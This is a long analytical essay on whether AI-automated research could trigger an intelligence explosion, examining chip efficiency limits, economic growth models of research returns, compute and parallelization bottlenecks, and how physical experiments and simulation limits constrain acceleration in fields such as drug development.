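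So far the gain is small, since conventional AI chips improve by a factor of 1.41 in little more than a year. Vaire made the chip with an older 22 nm process, and eeNews Europe reports that the company kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the resonator, the part that recycles the energy. Vaire intends its second chip to be competitive in performance, power and area. Ice River shows that a working circuit can recover energy at a useful speed, but not that the saving can grow to a factor of a thousand.

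### Half a century at today's pace

Forethought's factor of 3 million means that energy efficiency would have to double about 21.5 times to reach the Landauer limit, since 2^21.5 ≈ 3 million. If AI sped nothing up, those doublings would come at the existing pace.

The current rate at which AI chips are becoming more energy-efficient is uncertain because published figures disagree. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. But growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits the 40% figure. The 2026 article also says that the B200 of 2024 does about three times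 as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

| Limit | Possible improvement | Doublings | Years at 40% a year | Years at one doubling per 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation | 3,000,000 times | 21.5 | 44 | 58 |
| 100 erasures | 300,000 times | 18.2 | 37 | 49 |
| 1,000 erasures | 30,000 times | 14.9 | 31 | 40 |
| 100 erasures, each at 100 times the minimum | 3,000 times | 11.6 | 24 | 31 |
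| Silicon, by Ho and colleagues' estimate | 207 times | 7.7 | 16 | 21 |

Without any acceleration, chips would reach Forethought's limit in 44 to 58 years. They would reach the limit in the silicon estimate around 2038 to 2043, counting from the H100's release in 2022.

Manufacturers' claims suggest much faster progress. Axios reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips are expected to deliver up to ten times the performance per watt of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Such claims can reflect better memory, networking and software as well as more efficient arithmetic. By Sharma's figures, a Rubin chip does no more operations per joule than a B200, because it uses roughly twice the power.

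History suggests that the pace can change. Ho and colleagues report that computers' energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. At the older pace, 21.5 doublings would take 32 years. AI chips have recently become much more efficient by working with shorter numbers, which have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further.

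Silicon would supply about eight of the 21.5 doublings needed to reach the Landauer limit. The rest would have to come from a technology that no manufacturer can yet sell, so without faster research, the 44 to 58 years implied by a steady trend may well be too optimistic.

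## How research effort turns into technical progress

If chips keep improving at the existing pace, they will reach Forethought's version of the Landauer limit in 44 to 58 years. With a larger research workforce, they would reach it sooner. How much sooner depends on how much progress each extra unit of research produces, and on how quickly that amount falls as the easy improvements run out.

### The growth model

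Economists usually describe this with one formula:

growth rate of a technology = c × E^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of operations a chip performs per joule. E is the research effort going into it, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same workforce makes progress half as fast once the technology has doubled.

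Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort put into it doubles.

The value of r matters most when the technology does the research that improves it. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips, and software twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. For simplicity, let λ be 1. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

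| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third doubling | 22 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 14.5 years | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| All ten doublings | 53 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

When r is 0.7, the workforce keeps growing, but the problems get harder even faster, so progress slows. When r is 1, the two effects cancel out. When r is 1.5, progress accelerates so much that any number of doublings after the tenth would fit into another six months. Yudkowsky's four-year sum is the extreme case, in which β is zero and ideas never get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 in any real technology, because physical limits stop further improvement.

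### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known measurements of how ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) reports that keeping up Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that results like this one make an intelligence explosion doubtful. An explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and he expects it to slow much sooner as ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks appear.

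The 18-fold increase in chip research effort supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. It amounts to about 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so, which makes r about 5. If denser chips had supplied proportionally more researchers, the workforce would have grown two-million-fold, when it needed to grow only 18-fold. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Thorstad's point about duration still stands, though, because an r measured over the past forty years may not hold for the next twenty doublings.

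Some evidence suggests that r, the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of research, is already falling. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. If chip research doubled about every ten years throughout, r for energy efficiency dropped from about 7 to about 4. This estimate is rough because research may have grown unevenly.

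Reaching Forethought's limit takes 21.5 more doublings of energy efficiency. If r stays at 4, cumulative research effort has to double 5.4 times, which requires about 40 times as much chip research as everyone has done so far. Given how fast research effort has grown, all past chip research amounts to about 15 years of work at today's level, so the remaining work would take today's researchers about 600 years. An AI workforce that started out equal to them and grew fivefold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, could do it in a little over four years. But if r falls to 1, perhaps because silicon reaches its limits and its replacement is much harder to develop, the remaining work would be about 3 million times all past chip research, instead of 40 times.

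Another way to estimate the time is to assume a speed-up and apply it to the existing pace.

| Assumed speed-up | Time to the silicon limit (207 times better) | Time to Forethought's Landauer limit (3 million times better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16–21 years | 44–58 years |
| 3 times | 5–7 years | 15–19 years |
| 10 times | 1.6–2.1 years | 4.4–5.8 years |
| 30 times | 6–8 months | 1.5–1.9 years |

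The last row is hard to believe because it has chip efficiency doubling about once a month, while a factory needs around three months to process a single wafer of advanced chips. Even the slower rows assume that the speed-up applies to everything involved in making a better chip, including the parts that research can't speed up.

### Returns to AI software research

The same ratio of doublings gives r for AI software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at the leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07, which means that software efficiency has doubled slightly more often than the number of people working on it.

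Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found higher values. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The estimate for language models is the highest and the only one whose 90% interval (1.07 to 3.2) lies entirely above 1. The data are crude because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. The results therefore depend on where they drew each subfield's boundaries.

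Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how fast AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each time software doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in five weeks.

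The weak point in this calculation is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers got in each other's way less as their numbers grew. Most models assume the opposite. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, reaching a tenfold pace takes two and a half years. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, it takes about three years and requires software to improve a million-fold, compared with 360-fold when λ is 1.40.

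The estimates of r could also be wrong. Chan and colleagues explain that computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover. Some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on larger computers, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, and including them would raise r.

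Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to correct for such effects. It starts with an r of 1.4 from image-recognition software, doubles it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raises it to 4 for improvements after training. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because returns get worse over time. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Several of these corrections are judgement calls, and they are large enough to change whether the estimate implies an explosion or a slowdown.

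Forethought also models a sudden jump in pace when AI takes over research, which Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out. It imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Based partly on surveys of AI researchers, it guesses that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with 8 as the middle value. After that, r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. AI makes more than three years' worth of progress within one year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years' worth in about 20%.

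Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, when the new workforce arrives. If every quantity in Forethought's formula takes its middle value, progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at about 9 times, and then slows. The feedback loop raises the initial pace by only about 14%, though it keeps the pace high for months. The loop matters much more if r starts well above 1.2.

### Room for better software

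How long software could keep improving depends on how far it is from its limits. Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. A given amount of computing power would then train AI as capable as today's software could train with about a trillion times as much.

The estimate adds the improvement software would need to learn as efficiently as a person to the improvement possible beyond that. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while a person grows up and learns. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP and that each operation would be as useful as one of the brain's, so software would need to improve by five orders of magnitude to match a person. Forethought estimates that learning systems could then improve on the brain by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

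The part about the brain is mostly guesswork. The largest item is a possible gain of 10 to 100,000 times from more data. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of information in thirty years, assuming one per second. A language model with that many connections would be trained on far more data, but nobody knows whether brains would benefit from more data in the same way. Forethought also includes factors for better teaching material, algorithms that biology can't implement, and direct communication between copies, among others. The high guesses multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought cuts to 10 because some gains may overlap.

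The 10²⁹ FLOP figure also rests on an assumption. Forethought published it in March 2025, before GPT-6 existed, and assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records later that year was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using Grok 4's figure instead shrinks the gap to human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and lowers the midpoint of the total from 12 to just under 10. The lower total applies only if a model trained with that little compute can match human experts, which Grok 4 could not. The uncertainty about the brain is larger than this correction.

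Ten or twelve orders of magnitude of headroom would be enough for 33 to 40 doublings. A lack of headroom therefore probably wouldn't stop an acceleration early on, but other things might.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments take computing power. If the number of chips stays fixed, a growing AI workforce has to share them. The growth model can include this by making the pace depend on two inputs, cognitive labour L and computing power C:

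pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today L, C and the pace all equal 1. The number ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour and no extra chips, the pace can reach only

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post from Forethought, examines this objection, which Epoch AI had raised. Epoch used an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and machinery, taken from a study of American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.4, so software progress could never be more than about 6 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there were and however clever they were. (With an elasticity of exactly 0.7, the limit is 5.) Other estimates from the wider economy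 put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit progress to between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

According to the post, these figures overstate how constrained AI research is. The studies behind them compare ratios of labour to machinery that differ by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The studies also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. As AI software gets more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments, so one of the supposedly fixed inputs would grow too.

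A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number if the largest runs stay just as large. But according to the post, the number of such experiments that the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about a world with no new chips, since experiments below that size also grew much larger over those years.

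One reader of the post found a problem with the formula. If an AI industry had today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob, he would calculate from an elasticity of 0.7 that unlimited help could speed up his work only a few times over. Yet today's industry is far more than a few times as fast as Bob. The formula gives a low maximum from any starting point because it assumes that labour and computing power are in balance at the start. The real maximum is higher than 6 if the industry now has more computing power than its researchers can use well, and lower if it is already short of computing power.

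The post's final estimate of ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would allow at least a 32-fold speed-up. The post gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Direct evidence from AI research is scarce and mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but might if small experiments are enough.

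### Dividing the work

Adding researchers also helps only if there are separate things for them to do. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard growth model gets this wrong for very large workforces. Trammell points out that in the model, enough researchers can produce any pace of progress, because each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, however small λ is.

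His counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find an improvement, make the change and test it, usually several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let more engineers contribute by testing many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". They include software that coordinates AI agents, which would otherwise duplicate each other's work. Copies of one model are particularly likely to duplicate work because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

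After AI takes over research, the pace of progress depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard model is right. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology in general, the explosion happens later. If they improve only just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, AI research may become permanently faster without accelerating further, so even an r well above 1 would not guarantee an explosion.

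Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers, because copies of an AI share knowledge far more easily than people do. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI systems think in more varied ways than people do. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises, so Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. These tests would cost little compared with most of what AI companies do, and the results would replace a guess that all the other models depend on.

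### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

The estimates of r so far assume that AI does all the research. At present people still do much of it, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse this partial feedback by multiplying the strengths of the links in the feedback loop. Suppose, for example, that a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output improves AI by 1.2%. The product is 0.6, so each round of improvement is only 0.6 times as large as the one before, and the acceleration dies out unless people add more chips or researchers.

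A rough calculation suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. AI could also get much better at tests of AI research without getting much better at useful work in general, so an AI company could see rapid progress on those tests while the rest of the economy saw little.

In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call its numbers very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's finding therefore applies to AI as people use it now, and is compatible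 with an explosion after further automation.

Tadepalli estimates how likely that is by separating two kinds of progress. AI has to become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks. Without gains in capability, the tasks that people still had to do would hold up the work, and without gains in efficiency, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. The usual models don't account for this because they treat many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones.

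Tadepalli measures capability with METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both numbers are very uncertain. In simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an explosion. The figure also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would lower it. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, which AI companies could measure and publish.

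*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other fields. Growth can't really become infinite, as with Yudkowsky's sum, but the result shows that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. In the model, tasks that resist automation don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over the other tasks fast enough.

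### A century of progress in a decade

Faster AI research improves other technologies only if the extra research effort carries over to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would, and that the world would then probably make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

When the growth model is applied to the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, r is about 0.3, much lower than for chips or AI software. By this measure, technology in general can't sustain its own acceleration, so the extra research effort has to come from the growth of AI. In the model, research effort that grows 4% a year raises productivity by 1.25% a year, so a century of progress at that rate means a 3.5-fold rise in productivity.

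Making progress ten times as fast immediately takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Altogether, effort has to rise about 600-fold. If it builds up gradually instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year.

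Even their conservative scenario, in which AI research effort grows fivefold every year, is far above that. Effort would grow ten-million-fold in ten years, which they calculate would produce about three centuries of progress. The conclusion would hold even if the estimated growth of AI research effort were far off. It depends much more on whether the formula still works for a workforce ten million times larger, because the formula is based on economic data from decades in which research effort grew by about 4% a year.

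In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula, suggested by Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. The ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is close enough to ten times that their case is no longer clear, particularly because the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

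The result is weaker still over the whole decade, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end. If effort grows fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6%, and the ten years bring about 70 years of progress at the 1.5% rate. If ideas also get harder to find, with β at 2.4 as before, this falls to about 35 years, which would still be much faster than today. The same AI workforce therefore produces anything from 35 to 300 years of progress in a decade, depending on which formula is right for numbers of researchers that nobody has observed.

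MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that physical experiments and equipment would slow some fields more than others. They reply that a century's worth of progress is an average, so fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for a lack of progress in medicine and particle physics. This defends their claim about technology as a whole, but not the claim that technology would approach physical limits. A century of progress in mathematics wouldn't make transistors smaller or batteries lighter unless someone also built and tested better ones.

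## Why physical experiments limit the pace

Anyone who designs a better transistor, battery or drug still has to make and test it. Thinking faster doesn't shorten all of that work, because it doesn't change how quickly cells divide, metals corrode or crystals form.

Genewein and colleagues name three sources of delay: chemical reactions take time, objects with mass take time to move, and some systems, such as weather and living organisms, are too complex to simulate precisely for long. An AI might propose new laws of physics at digital speed, but it could confirm them only as fast as experiments could be run. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even AI that is generally more capable than people might not accelerate technology much, partly because experiments take time.

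### Fast thinking and slow tests

Amdahl's law shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that a fraction s of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, and that the rest is thinking, which AI makes k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

In a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two years of experiments, the experimental share s is 20%. If AI thinks ten times as fast as people, the project takes 2.8 years. If AI thinks infinitely fast, the project still takes two years, a fivefold speed-up.

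The maximum speed-up rises if better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. With half the experiments, the project takes one year, and with a tenth of them, about ten weeks. The table shows the maximum speed-up, with infinitely fast thinking, for three kinds of project.

| Share of time spent on experiments | All experiments needed | Half needed | A tenth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
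| 20% | 5 times | 10 times | 50 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on their book's website. But they think the constraint is much weaker than it looks, because they expect a clever AI to find ways to spend less time waiting for experiments.

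The waiting time depends on how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence and how long each round takes. Twenty month-long rounds take twenty months, no matter how many laboratories take part. AI could shorten the wait by needing fewer rounds or making each round shorter.

### Fewer rounds

Running many experiments at once reduces the number of rounds, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a reaction works at only one of a million possible settings, and each test shows whether the right setting is higher or lower. A chemist who runs one test at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, needs 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Running 999 tests at once cuts this to two rounds. The first narrows the settings to a thousand, and the second finds the right one. So 999 times as much equipment makes the search only ten times faster.

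An AI could also learn more from each test. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest running complicated experiments whose results are hard to untangle, since a fast thinker could untangle them quickly. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, ten tests can identify it. An experimenter numbers the compounds in binary, using ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching digit of the right compound's number is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The method fails if compounds interfere with one another, and it needs more tests if several of them work or if the results are noisy.

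The main purpose of a self-driving laboratory is to choose the next experiment well. Software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to pick the next one. In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities at once, to find a mixture that produces hydrogen from water under light. The best mixture was six times as active as the initial ones.

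*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that such software typically needed about a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result as the method it was compared with. That would raise the maximum in the first row of the table from 5 to 30. However, the other method was often random choice, and a good chemist does better than that, so the gain over present practice is probably smaller.

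Large language models can now direct this kind of work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory over six rounds, cutting the cost of making a protein in a mixture taken from cells by 40%. The laboratory ran about 6,000 reactions per round, so most of its speed came from running tests side by side. The result covers only one protein, and people still helped to run the laboratory.

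Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could sometimes skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They give the example of early GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with and without Einstein's corrections. This approach works when there are few possibilities, but with ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties, the device would have to work in 1,024 cases.

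### Shorter rounds

Better instruments can make each experiment faster. In 2025, Delgado-Licona and colleagues at North Carolina State University described a self-driving laboratory for making quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. Earlier machines mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish, and then measured the product. The new one continuously changes and measures the mixture as it flows through a tube, which gives at least ten times as much data in the same period.

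Engineers can also speed up the process they want to observe. To check that a chip will last ten years, they run it hot, because heat speeds up most kinds of chemical damage. The acceleration is

exp[(E/k_B) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the energy barrier for the damage, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin. For a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 55 to 125 °C makes the damage happen 78 times as fast, so 47 days stand in for ten years. But the test is valid only if heat speeds up the same failure that would occur in normal use. A new material may fail in a way that nobody has seen, and engineers may not find out how temperature affects it until they have watched some devices age normally.

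Biology offers fewer such shortcuts. A researcher can't heat a mouse to make it age faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI ordering a single bacterium with genes for making every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. That could save many deliveries, but bacteria can't easily make every drug, and the researcher would still have to wait to see how each one affected an animal.

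### What computers can simulate

A good enough simulation could replace an experiment, but often the calculation is too large even when the laws of physics are known. Electrons and atoms obey quantum mechanics, in which a group of particles can be in a combination of all its possible states at once. If each particle has two states, an exact description of n particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, or some 18 million gigabytes, and for 300 particles it is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

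More computing power helps little, because each extra particle doubles the memory needed. A computer with a million times as much memory could handle only about 20 more particles. Forethought thinks better AI software might increase effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude. Even if the same gain applied to this kind of calculation, it would allow only about 40 more particles.

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses this difficulty to argue against an intelligence explosion. He notes that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the problem is still hard. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that exact solutions are rarely necessary. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also extremely hard in the worst case, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities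 that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Gwern adds that a quantum computer could simulate quantum systems without storing all those numbers.

Chemists rely on approximations, and the computation needed for a common one grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a million times more computing power allows a hundred times more atoms. But small errors in energy can cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. An error of 0.12 electronvolts in the energy barrier to a reaction is ordinary for such methods, and at room temperature it makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 100. That may be accurate enough to discard hopeless candidates, but not to predict whether one atom in a million will end up in the wrong place.

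In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend a forecast only a little. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by ten doublings, or about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

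In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that any method of predicting the result takes about as many steps as the system itself does. This limit applies to AI as much as to people, but it doesn't determine whether a simulation or an experiment is faster. A computer can simulate a million years of planetary motion in far less time. But a computer that needs 17 minutes to simulate a microsecond of a molecule's motion is a billion times slower than the molecule, so for molecules the experiment is often faster.

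The existence of these limits on prediction doesn't show that people are close to reaching them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a forecasting tournament on world events in which the best participants predicted 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted 100 days ahead. Engineers can also avoid much of the problem by designing things whose behavior is easy to predict. They don't need to predict every swirl of air around a wing if they know the average force on it, and they can choose a stiff part over a floppy one. An AI could do the same when designing machines, but not when trying to cure a disease, because it would have to work with the body as it is.

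### How much a few observations can reveal

A sufficiently intelligent AI might also need fewer experiments because it could learn more from existing data. Yudkowsky gives an extreme version of this view in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

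Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits how much can be learned. On average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But a single picture can contain millions of bits, and he thinks human scientists come nowhere near using all the information they have.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, answers that most of those bits contain no information about gravity. After 20 frames, the AI knows that the apple accelerates steadily, and the next 2,000 frames add almost nothing. The fall also doesn't show that masses attract each other. The ground might push or pull on everything, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To rule out these explanations, the AI would have to see two small objects attract each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a light breeze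 pushes on them with billions of times more force. In ten seconds, gravity would move each apple by roughly a nanometre. (Titotal's own figure is a tenth of that, but no webcam could detect either.) Henry Cavendish did measure this attraction in the 1790s, using heavy lead balls and a purpose-built apparatus shielded from draughts.

The two claims are partly compatible. An AI could write down general relativity as one possibility among many, as Yudkowsky says, and still have no evidence for preferring it. It would need that evidence to build anything with the theory.

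Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein. General relativity became famous after astronomers tested it during an eclipse in 1919, but it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it before the test. Intelligence replaced a new experiment here, but only because astronomers had already discovered the oddity through generations of telescope observations. Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI. They think it highly improbable that a present-day model trained only on writings from before Newton could work out general relativity, however much of that writing it had.

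A real AI with internet access could look up the known laws of physics, as titotal notes in a follow-up post, so it would not have to start from a falling apple. But nobody has measured some of the facts it would need, such as how a new insulator behaves after a year inside a chip, or which of the proposed reactions for building diamond atom by atom work. An AI might find such an answer immediately if it is hidden in published data, but otherwise someone has to do the experiment.

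### Medicine after AlphaFold

Protein structure is the clearest case of AI replacing experiments. In a 2020 contest, the organisers asked competitors to predict, from sequences, protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a measurement. AlphaFold used patterns it had learned from known structures, without simulating how each protein folds.

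AlphaFold has affected drug development times much less than it has affected structural biology. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates that a typical drug takes 13.5 years to develop. Finding and refining the molecule takes 4.5 years, laboratory and animal safety tests take one, trials in people take 6.5, and approval takes 1.5. AlphaFold speeds up only part of the first stage. Even if AI reduced that whole stage to nothing, a drug would still take nine years, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

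AI sped up the design of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, but trials in patients are still slow. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety testing after about 18 months. Results from the first trial to test for a benefit in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than three years after the first person took the drug. The trial followed 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so the drug needs a larger trial, which will take years.

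AI has also not yet removed the uncertainty that makes trials necessary. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. This is well above the usual rate. In second-stage trials, which test whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will help patients.

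Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about biology as a whole. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guesses that AI could speed up progress in the field at least tenfold, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of advances into 5 to 10. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as people and directing real experiments.

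Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, so he thinks they depend more on skill than on lengthy experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This is good evidence that a lack of ideas sometimes limits progress, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup, because it is easy to see in hindsight which of many odd facts about bacteria was worth pursuing.

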